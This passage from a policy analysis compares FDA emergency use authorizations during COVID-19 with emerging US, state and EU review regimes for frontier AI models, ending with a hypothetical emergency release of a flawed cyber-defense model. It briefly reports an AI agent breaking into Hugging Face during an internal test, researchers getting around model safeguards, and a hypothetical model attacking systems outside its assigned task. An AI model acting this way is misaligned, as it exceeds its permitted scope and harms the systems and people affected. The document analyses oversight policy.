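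Outside advisers made it even harder for the FDA to back away from the guidance. According to an FDA presentation, they broadly agreed at the October meeting that the evidence for a vaccine EUA should not fall below the standard in the new guidance. The agency had also promised to hold an open committee meeting before it authorized any vaccine, and planned to publish the briefing papers at least two business days beforehand. If the FDA had then authorized a vaccine on weak evidence, reporters and scientists could have compared its decision with the data.

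The companies had their own reasons to resist haste, since a company that sells many vaccines has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain from a few weeks' head start. In September, nine vaccine developers jointly pledged to seek authorization only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their product was safe and effective. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, told a symposium on 6 October that the companies would follow the guidance because they most needed the public to see that the FDA was doing its job.

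The pledge mattered because the White House depended on the companies to apply for authorization. HHS had requested the hydroxychloroquine and plasma authorizations itself, but it could hardly do the same for a vaccine whose trial data belonged to a manufacturer. This dependence would have offered less protection if a company had been desperate to sell or if the government had run the trial.

The stricter standard may have delayed vaccination by up to about four weeks while infections were rising, since Pfizer had been talking about results by late October and applied on 20 November. The delay would have seemed worthwhile if a serious side effect had appeared in the second month of follow-up. None did, and supporters of a faster decision can fairly say that some people died waiting. But nobody could have known that in October, and many people would have refused a vaccine that they thought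 the president had rushed.

### What has changed since 2020

Hahn came to believe that the FDA, which is still part of HHS, should be more independent of the department. He told the House panel that it was "problematic" for others to be able to reverse a scientific agency's decisions. Independence would remove the secretary's legal power over drug approvals and one layer of clearance. Independence alone would not have stopped Trump's tweets or Meadows's telephone call, because neither man worked at HHS. Preventing such pressure would require legal protection against the commissioner's dismissal, which would also make it harder for voters to do anything about an FDA that was too slow or wrong.

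In April 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a more modest proposal. It recommended that the FDA and three other HHS agencies write procedures for defining and reporting political interference in scientific decisions, and train their staff. It had found that none of the four had such procedures. Some employees had seen what they considered interference but had not reported it, in some cases because they feared retaliation or did not know how. The House panel held a hearing on the subject the same month, *Ensuring Scientific Integrity at Our Nation's Public Health Agencies* (2022). Reporting procedures could help a reviewer whose manager pressures her, but they offer much less to a commissioner under pressure from the president's chief of staff.

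Trump returned to office in January 2025 and chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, as health secretary. The FDA fired hundreds of reviewers, researchers and inspectors in February and rehired some of them a week later, according to ABC News' *Trump's FDA nominee faces Senate questions after agency layoffs and resignations*. Political leaders now pressed the agency to restrict vaccines. In April, Sara Brenner, a senior FDA official, told the vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to CBS News. The FDA approved the vaccine in May with new restrictions and follow-up requirements.

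On 27 August 2025, the day the plasma authorization ended, the FDA revoked the remaining EUAs for COVID-19 vaccines. Fully approved vaccines stayed on the market, but only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that raised their risk. Children under five lost access to Pfizer's vaccine, which they could get only under an EUA. The government had a reasonable argument that the emergency was over and that approved products existed. But the revocation also showed how little security an EUA gives a company. The FDA can revoke an EUA largely at its own discretion, whereas it must normally give the company notice and a chance to contest the decision before revoking a full license.

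Pressure to approve products also continued. Brenner helped oversee a program that sped up the review of drugs the administration favored, and outside legal experts questioned whether it met the FDA's scientific and regulatory standards. Former commissioner Marty Makary said in November 2026 that officials had put "repeated pressure" on him to approve fruit-flavored vapes.

The Senate tried to get assurances from Trump's next FDA nominee, Heidi Overton, a physician on the White House staff. BioSpace's *US senators grill FDA nominee Overton on ability to ‘stand up’* reports that at her hearing in September 2026, Senator Cassidy recalled that Kennedy had given him guarantees on vaccines, then broken them and said the president had told him to do something else. Cassidy asked Overton what she would do in that position. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA nominee voices support for vaccines at Senate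 hearing scrutinizing Trump administration* (2026) reports that she said she would "follow the statutory requirements" and give Trump her best advice. That is a weak promise for emergency authorizations, because the requirements leave so much to judgment.

The White House withdrew Overton's nomination in November for lack of support in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *White House pulls FDA chief nominee Heidi Overton before hearing, Axios says* (2026). At the end of that month the administration made Brenner, who had spent the previous months as a senior counselor to Kennedy, acting commissioner. Acting heads can typically serve for about seven months. CBS News said temporary officials might run the FDA for the rest of Trump's term because Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January 2027. Hahn at least had the standing of a Senate-confirmed commissioner, whereas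 the administration can replace an acting commissioner without Senate approval.

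## AI safety reviews in force and their emergency exceptions

Section 564 lets the FDA set aside Congress's ban on selling drugs without approval. No American law imposes a comparable rule on AI. As of December 2026, a company may release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, without the government's permission. Federal review of such models is formally voluntary, and state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. Some uses of AI face stricter rules, and some of those rules have emergency exceptions.

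### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created the federal review on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

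The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for the government to test models before their developers release them. A developer can ask whether a model is covered and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners, which the developer can help the government choose, receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* wrongly describes the period as the 30 days before public release, which may come later.

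The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump could hardly have created one by himself, since an executive order can impose new duties only by using powers that a law already grants (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly called for voluntary access up to 90 days before release, and the White House pulled it in May after Trump worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.

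The order leaves out most of what an FDA drug review includes. It sets no safety standard, does not call for a verdict from the testers, and does not specify what should happen if they find a danger. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the last omission when Trump signed the order. The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers could decline to take part, officials could define "covered" narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

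### Whether the review works as approval

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that they were close. On 5 August, De Mooy wrote that the White House now intended to keep the framework secret and had so far run the process informally, without published criteria or defined timelines. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that assesses AI models, to stop publishing its findings.

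Lawyers doubted from the start that the review would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" and noted the substantial machinery behind it. That month, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, went further in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, arguing that the order had created a licensing system in practice. He cited OpenAI, which appeared to be limiting its new model GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials who would decide, knew what a company had to do to win a general release, so Ball expected the officials to answer "no" every time until they had a standard.

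Ball had by then joined OpenAI, which stood to gain from faster releases. His prediction was also too gloomy, since De Mooy describes GPT-5.6's restricted rollout as lasting two weeks. But OpenAI did hold back a finished product though no law required it to, and De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. About 100 organizations had access under these arrangements in early August, and officials had not published their criteria for choosing them.

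For those weeks the review worked as a kind of approval, but without the known legal standard and contestable decision that a drug company gets. OpenAI's position was closer to the FDA's in September 2020, when the agency was waiting for the White House to clear its vaccine guidance and no one would say yes or no.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much pressure developers have felt since August. The reviews were still legally voluntary in mid-November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer gave that as a reason to make them mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

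### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restriction

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to take two AI models off the market. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own employees.

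Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days later. (De Mooy's figure of 19 days apparently counts both the first day and the last.)

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. When Rasser wrote in late July, it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had asked for restrictions on the use of its models, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A senior Pentagon official had also publicly called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar". The known facts are consistent with a real alarm, retaliation, or some of each. Outsiders could not tell which without the technical evidence, just as nobody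 could tell from an EUA letter whether the official who signed it had yielded to pressure.

The legal basis was uncertain too. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is not settled whether these rules cover a foreign customer who types questions into a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. The company also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance.

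Legion had a reason to challenge the department's authority rather than its judgment. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, much as section 564 does for EUAs, so a plaintiff who argued only that Lutnick had misread the evidence would probably have lost.

An EUA lifts a prohibition, whereas Lutnick's letter imposed one on a product that had been legal to sell the day before. A weak restriction can deprive people of a useful product, rather than exposing them to a useless one as a weak EUA can. But the government could lift the restriction as freely as it had imposed it. De Mooy notes that the government published no criteria for the shutdown and defined no path to reinstatement, so the public had no standard for judging whether 30 June was too early or too late.

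### What the states require

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 is the best-known state law on frontier models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to verify their claims.

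Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting a model down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The reporting requirement in the compromise he signed a year later covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. An emergency waiver of any of these laws would excuse a company from disclosure rather than from a safety test, since none of them requires a model to pass one.

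### Exceptions to rules on particular uses of AI

Rules for narrower uses of AI are closer to the FDA's model because they require someone to check a system before it is used. The European Union, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Defense Department have each included an exception in their rules.

| | EU AI Act, Article 46 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Defense Department Directive 3000.09 |
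|---|---|---|---|
| What it relaxes | The conformity assessment that a high-risk system must undergo before sale or use | Minimum safeguards for a federal agency's own high-impact AI | Senior review of certain autonomous weapons |
| Who can invoke it | A national market surveillance authority; in urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can act first | The agency's chief AI officer | The deputy secretary of defense |
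| On what ground | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets | The safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need |
| For how long | A limited period, while the assessment is completed | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Who must be told | The European Commission and the other member states | OMB, and the public in summary form | No public notice required |

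The European exception looks most like an EUA, but it relaxes less. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 46 allows a system to go into use before that assessment is complete, but the authority must itself conclude that the system meets the requirements. The standard therefore stays the same, whereas section 564 replaces "substantial evidence" with "may be effective".

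Other governments and the Commission have 15 days to object to an authorization. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it. No one outside HHS has that power over an EUA.

Article 46 is looser for the police. In an urgent case, they can use a high-risk system before it is authorized, provided they apply for authorization during or after the use without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results, but this does not undo any arrest they have already made using them.

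The exception has little to suspend so far because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so there is no outside approval to bypass. Products already covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices, follow the exceptions in those laws instead.

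OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place. The safeguards include testing before deployment, a written assessment of the system's likely effects, and continued monitoring. The memorandum applies to AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, and it excludes national security systems. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard without an emergency but must make a written determination about the particular system. The grounds for a waiver refer to "critical agency operations," a phrase that an official under pressure could stretch. However, the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. In August 2026, De Mooy cited OMB's waiver practice as a model for the secret frontier framework.

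Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews but not the separate legal review. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so legislators can learn about waivers that the public may never see.

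None of the three exceptions would help a company release a new frontier model quickly. The EU act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it does not require them to get approval before release.

### AI devices that the FDA authorized in the pandemic

The FDA has already applied section 564 to AI. Azar's declaration of 24 March 2020 covered medical devices, which legally include some software. By mid-2020 the FDA had authorized Eko's ELEFT, an algorithm that screens electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart, and CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive care patients are about to deteriorate. Both could plausibly help hospitals that were short of staff and wanted to limit staff contact with infected patients.

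A third device, the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, is an armband with light sensors that record the wearer's pulse for a few minutes. A machine learning model then checks the recording for patterns associated with infection, such as signs of abnormal clotting. In March 2021, the FDA authorized the monitor for use after a temperature check to screen people without symptoms.

The main study tested 467 people without symptoms, of whom 69 were infected. The monitor flagged 98.6 percent of the infected people and cleared 94.5 percent of the others. A second study, in a school, gave similar results.

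Those figures are impressive, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the infection is. If 1 percent of 10,000 people entering a building were infected, the monitor would flag about 99 of the 100 infected people and about 545 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. In the study, where 15 percent of participants were infected, about three quarters of the alarms were correct. The FDA handled this problem the right way by telling users that the monitor could not diagnose COVID-19.

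The evidence was about accuracy, and nobody had to show that screening with the armband prevented infections. It was still sensible to ask about accuracy, because each device did one job and investigators could check its output against a laboratory test, a heart scan or what later happened to the patient. Even without a randomized trial, this evidence was much easier to judge than the case series behind hydroxychloroquine.

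Some of this software later passed ordinary review. CLEWICU received FDA clearance in February 2021, less than a year after its EUA. Clearance, the usual route for moderate-risk devices, requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Eko obtained clearance in 2024 for a related algorithm that works with its electronic stethoscope. In these cases the EUA was a temporary step toward a permanent standard, as Congress intended, but no permanent standard exists for frontier models.

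### The proposals of November 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Other incidents followed. Legislators spent the autumn trying to create mandatory rules, and by the end of November, members of Congress, California's government and the AI developer Anthropic had all proposed some.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to the way the FDA approves drugs. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model had serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's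 recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Drug companies had much the same right until Congress abolished it in 1962.

Two other bills would regulate the developer more than the individual model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of one, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, but the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

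The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced, is further along. Under the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". The FDA must similarly weigh benefits and risks for every drug. But the verifier would assess the company continuously, and the company could release a model without waiting for the verifier's consent.

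Most of the proposals also include emergency powers, and these would stop models, not release them early:

| Proposal | Who could act | On what ground | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July summary) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; hearing and court review |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Not yet specified | "Serious and immediate danger" | Text still to come |
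| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A covered safety incident | Must first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials |
| California recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Least restrictive measure; court challenge; rescission when the danger passes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Judge must agree first |

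The FRONTIER Act has the most careful safeguards of these, and they differ sharply from those in section 564. The secretary would have to justify each order in writing, state what the developer must do to have it lifted, send it to Congress, and bear the burden of proof at a hearing. A final order could continue past 90 days only on a new finding, whereas an EUA can run for years. The act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not respond to such a risk with another letter like Lutnick's.

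Anthropic's draft goes further in the same direction. The Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic had just lost 18 days of sales to an unexplained order, so it had good reason to want a judge involved, but it also had a commercial interest in making orders hard to obtain. In an outline he published on 30 November, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

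The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. But the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach its sponsors cited, which began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others.

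California's recommendations came from a report Newsom ordered in September. His announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), calls for state baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could order a shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, and that companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical incidents. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the state would have to investigate afterward and update its guidance.

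Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The FRONTIER Act is more exact about the size of the harm, defining a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it requires the risk to be "foreseeable" and "material" without setting a minimum probability, just as section 564 sets none for "may be effective".

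A published scale of hazards could leave less room for argument. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes one modeled on the categories the government uses for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Within six months, federal agencies would publish the levels and the safeguards required at each, and federal examiners embedded in the companies would check compliance.

As their sponsors describe them, none of these proposals includes a power like the EUA to release a model in an emergency on weaker evidence of safety. An administration could still loosen the rules in other ways. Under the American AI Security Act, it could let the NSA's deadline pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers. The under secretary would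 have to invite public comment first but would not need to declare an emergency.

Congress had enacted none of the federal bills by the start of December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Trump can still veto what they pass. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), bipartisan interest creates openings for legislation, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. California may act sooner. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators from January to enact the recommendations.

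## Whether AI safety approvals could be relaxed in the same way

Before officials could authorize an AI model the way the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, Congress would have to ban companies from releasing models without approval and let someone lift that ban in an emergency. It has done neither, but prominent advocates have called for mandatory approval since at least 2023, and in May 2026 the White House briefly seemed to support it.

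### What people mean by an "FDA for AI"

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license AI much as the FDA approves drugs, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Three years later, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might order that models be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. He spoke after Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software.

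Taken literally, Hassett's standard is stricter than the FDA's, because the FDA approves drugs with dangerous side effects when their benefits are large enough. The White House soon backed away from his standard. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles said Trump would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy", according to a critical essay in the newsletter Out of Control, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The executive order Trump signed in June expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

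Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, took up the idea in October. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA that a drug should go on sale, and that this seems like the very least we should have for AI. His November proposal, reported in Libnanews' *AI*, is closer to what the FDA does. Companies would submit evidence of a model's likely benefits and harms to an international authority.

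In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) designed an approval process for AI based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to start training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer could release the model only after it had passed. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish three points at which a law could require approval: before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), and before it offers access through its own servers. They think Congress would have to pass new legislation, and they worry that ordinary administrative procedure would be too slow for AI. A legislator who shared that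 worry might well want an emergency exception.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. The institute thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

Critics object most often to delay. Out of Control points out that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. It cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. It also argues that officials get the blame when an approved drug does harm but not when patients die waiting for one.

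The other main objection is political. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that an AI regulator would fall under the influence of large companies and punish firms the administration disliked. Yet Londoño thinks the White House's informal reviews may be worse, because a regulator with a mandate from Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. This argument applies much better to ordinary drug approval than to emergency authorization, because Section 564 requires the FDA to publish its reasons but gives opponents almost no chance to contest them.

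No author appears to have directly compared AI approval with emergency use authorization. The AI Now Institute comes closest, noting that COVID-19 showed how decisions about medical products can become politicized, which led some people to suggest making the FDA independent. It does not consider what would happen if an AI law had its own emergency exception.

### A hypothetical emergency release

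In a hypothetical example, Congress forbids companies from releasing a frontier model until a new regulator in the Commerce Department finds substantial evidence that it is safe. Legislators worry about emergencies, so they copy section 564 into the law, replacing "disease" with "threat" and "product" with "model".

A developer submits a model that finds flaws in software and writes fixes for them. The regulator allows a model to attack computers outside its assigned task in at most 1 percent of simulated runs. This model does so in 6 of 200 runs, or 3 percent. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would do so in 6 or more of 200 runs less than 2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the regulator refuses approval.

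Weeks later, foreign hackers begin disabling hospitals and water plants through a flaw in common software. The homeland security secretary determines that this is an emergency, and the commerce secretary declares that it justifies the emergency release of models for cyber defense. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency asks the regulator, which has just refused the model, to authorize it. The president tells reporters that the model could stop the attacks.

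The regulator must first find that the threat can cause serious harm. This is easy to show because cyberattacks have already shut down hospitals, but as with the coronavirus in 2020, the finding is not evidence about the product. Deciding how broadly the declaration should describe the threat takes more judgment. A declaration that covers "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" may never end, because such attacks never stop. Even the COVID-19 declarations outlasted the general public health emergency.

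Next, it must be reasonable to believe that the model "may be effective" against the threat. The developer reports that the model found 40 of 50 flaws that engineers had planted in test software, and two companies say it helped them. This is better evidence than most AI testing could supply. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cyber tests are relatively objective because testers can check whether the model exploited a real flaw. But finding flaws in a laboratory does not show that overworked hospital staff would install the repairs before attackers found another way in. The regulator is about as far from proof as the FDA was when it had only cell-culture studies of hydroxychloroquine, but it would still be reasonable to believe that the model may help.

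The failed test matters most when the regulator weighs benefits against risks. Under the ordinary rule the failure settled the question, but under the exception it is one piece of evidence among several. Suppose the developer makes a quick fix and repeats the test 20 times without an attack. Even if the fix did nothing and the model still had a 3 percent failure rate, it would get through 20 clean runs 54 percent of the time. Officials could cite those runs to support release or the original 200 to oppose it.

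Official doubts about the test could also support arguments for or against approval. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's performance on safety benchmarks does not indicate how it will behave after release, partly because small changes to a request, such as different punctuation, can alter its behavior. A cautious reader would conclude that even a pass is weak evidence of safety, but an official under pressure could use the same argument to dismiss a failure.

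The cost-benefit calculation is no more reliable. If release has a 30 percent chance of preventing $2 billion in damage, its expected benefit is $600 million. If misuse or misbehavior of the model would cause $10 billion in damage, release is worth the risk only when the chance of that disaster is below 6 percent. A reviewer who puts the chance at 1 percent expects a net gain of $500 million, and one who puts it at 10 percent expects a net loss of $400 million. The test measured how often the model strayed in a simulation, not the chance of disaster that the reviewers disagree about.

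Finally, there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. This criterion should be harder to meet than it was in early 2020, when the FDA had approved nothing for COVID-19, because the regulator would presumably have approved older models that also find flaws. Officials would have to call those models inadequate. They could say that the new model finds more flaws and that the attackers may have something as good. Developers build new models to outperform old ones, so the new model would nearly always be better on some measure.

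The regulator could therefore lawfully refuse the model or authorize it without anyone claiming that it had passed its test. If Congress had also copied the clause that commits these decisions to the agency's discretion, a court would probably not review the choice.

### What would carry over from 2020

In the hypothetical, as in 2020, a cabinet secretary declares when the weaker standard applies. The regulator cannot prevent this by citing evidence about a particular model, because the declaration comes first and covers a whole category. After the declaration, the regulator has to defend each refusal during a crisis, whereas before it could have said that the law required it to refuse.

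Government agencies can also make the request, and many could do so for AI, since military, intelligence and civilian agencies all use these models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models and serves as industry's main point of contact in the government. If Congress put its regulator there, one secretary could sign the declaration, supervise the testers and look after the industry's interests. Azar was in a similar position in 2020, when he oversaw both BARDA and the FDA.

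An AI regulator might also be weaker than the FDA was. According to Federal News Network, a Trump-aligned think tank called CAISI "chronically underfunded" in 2026, with about 30 staff and $30 million in funding since 2024. According to AI Now Institute, the FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024 alone. A staff of 30 would have to accept much more without checking it than the FDA's reviewers do.

If an AI safety approval were relaxed under political pressure, few outsiders could contradict it. Hatheway (2026) observes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that make them, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. When HHS wanted to authorize convalescent plasma, the NIH had the expertise to object, and a British university could run the trial that settled whether it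 worked. Independent AI testers such as the nonprofit METR depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

Pressure over timing would probably be stronger for AI. Out of Control notes that models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, whereas a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. A one-month delay would use up 7 to 10 percent of such a model's useful life. Unlike the vaccine companies of 2020, an AI developer with a competitor close behind might think a few weeks' lead worth the risk of a scandal, and White House pressure for speed would then suit the developer.

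### Where the comparison breaks down

When the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and plasma, it mainly relaxed the requirement to prove *benefit*. Both treatments had safety records, so the agency had a fair idea of how much harm a mistake could do, but it was guessing about the benefit. It insisted on a large trial for new vaccines, whose risks it did not know. An AI exception would relax the requirement to prove *safety*, and in the hypothetical, the exception is for a model that testers have already found unsafe.

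The benefits would be uncertain as well. The AI Now Institute criticizes AI policy for concentrating on harm and rarely requiring developers to prove that their systems work. Officials would then be weighing unknown benefits against unknown risks, which makes a test of only whether benefits outweigh risks less demanding than it was for a familiar drug, although the stakes could be higher.

#### People who never agreed

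A patient offered an authorized drug must receive a fact sheet and can refuse the drug. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system from the people they use it on, who often have less power and no say. If a criminal got hold of the model in the hypothetical, the victims might be customers of a bank or a water company who had never heard of the model, and a fact sheet could not give them a choice.

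Drugs can also harm people who don't take them. Demand for hydroxychloroquine left less of it for people with lupus, who had not agreed to that. But most of a drug's harm falls on those who take it, and a doctor who sees a bad reaction can stop the treatment. If Congress also copied for AI the liability protection that covers emergency medicines, people harmed by the model could sue only over willful misconduct.

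#### Withdrawal

Whether officials could reverse an emergency release depends on how the developer released the model. A model that runs on a company's servers is easier to withdraw than a drug. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for every customer when the government restricted it, whereas the FDA never knew how much stockpiled hydroxychloroquine had reached patients.

By contrast, once thousands of people have copied a model's published weights, the regulator cannot retrieve them by revoking its approval, or stop anyone from running the model privately. The regulator could require the developer to keep the weights secret as a condition of release, but someone could still steal them, a risk that Salvador treats as serious throughout a model's development. Even if the model were shut down promptly, attackers would keep what they had already learned about other people's software.

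#### No trial to force a reversal

The RECOVERY trial's result ended the hydroxychloroquine authorization, but AI has no accepted test of that kind. Salvador lists reliable safety experiments among the main unsolved problems for approval. Just Security acknowledges that a model behaves differently depending on who uses it, how they adjust it and what other systems it connects to.

Researchers could borrow part of the method by choosing at random which of 200 water companies receive the model first and comparing break-ins between the two groups. This could show whether the model helps defenders, but not how much the release helps attackers, because an attacker with the model can strike companies in either group. Even if break-ins doubled in both groups, the companies with the model might still have fewer than those without it.

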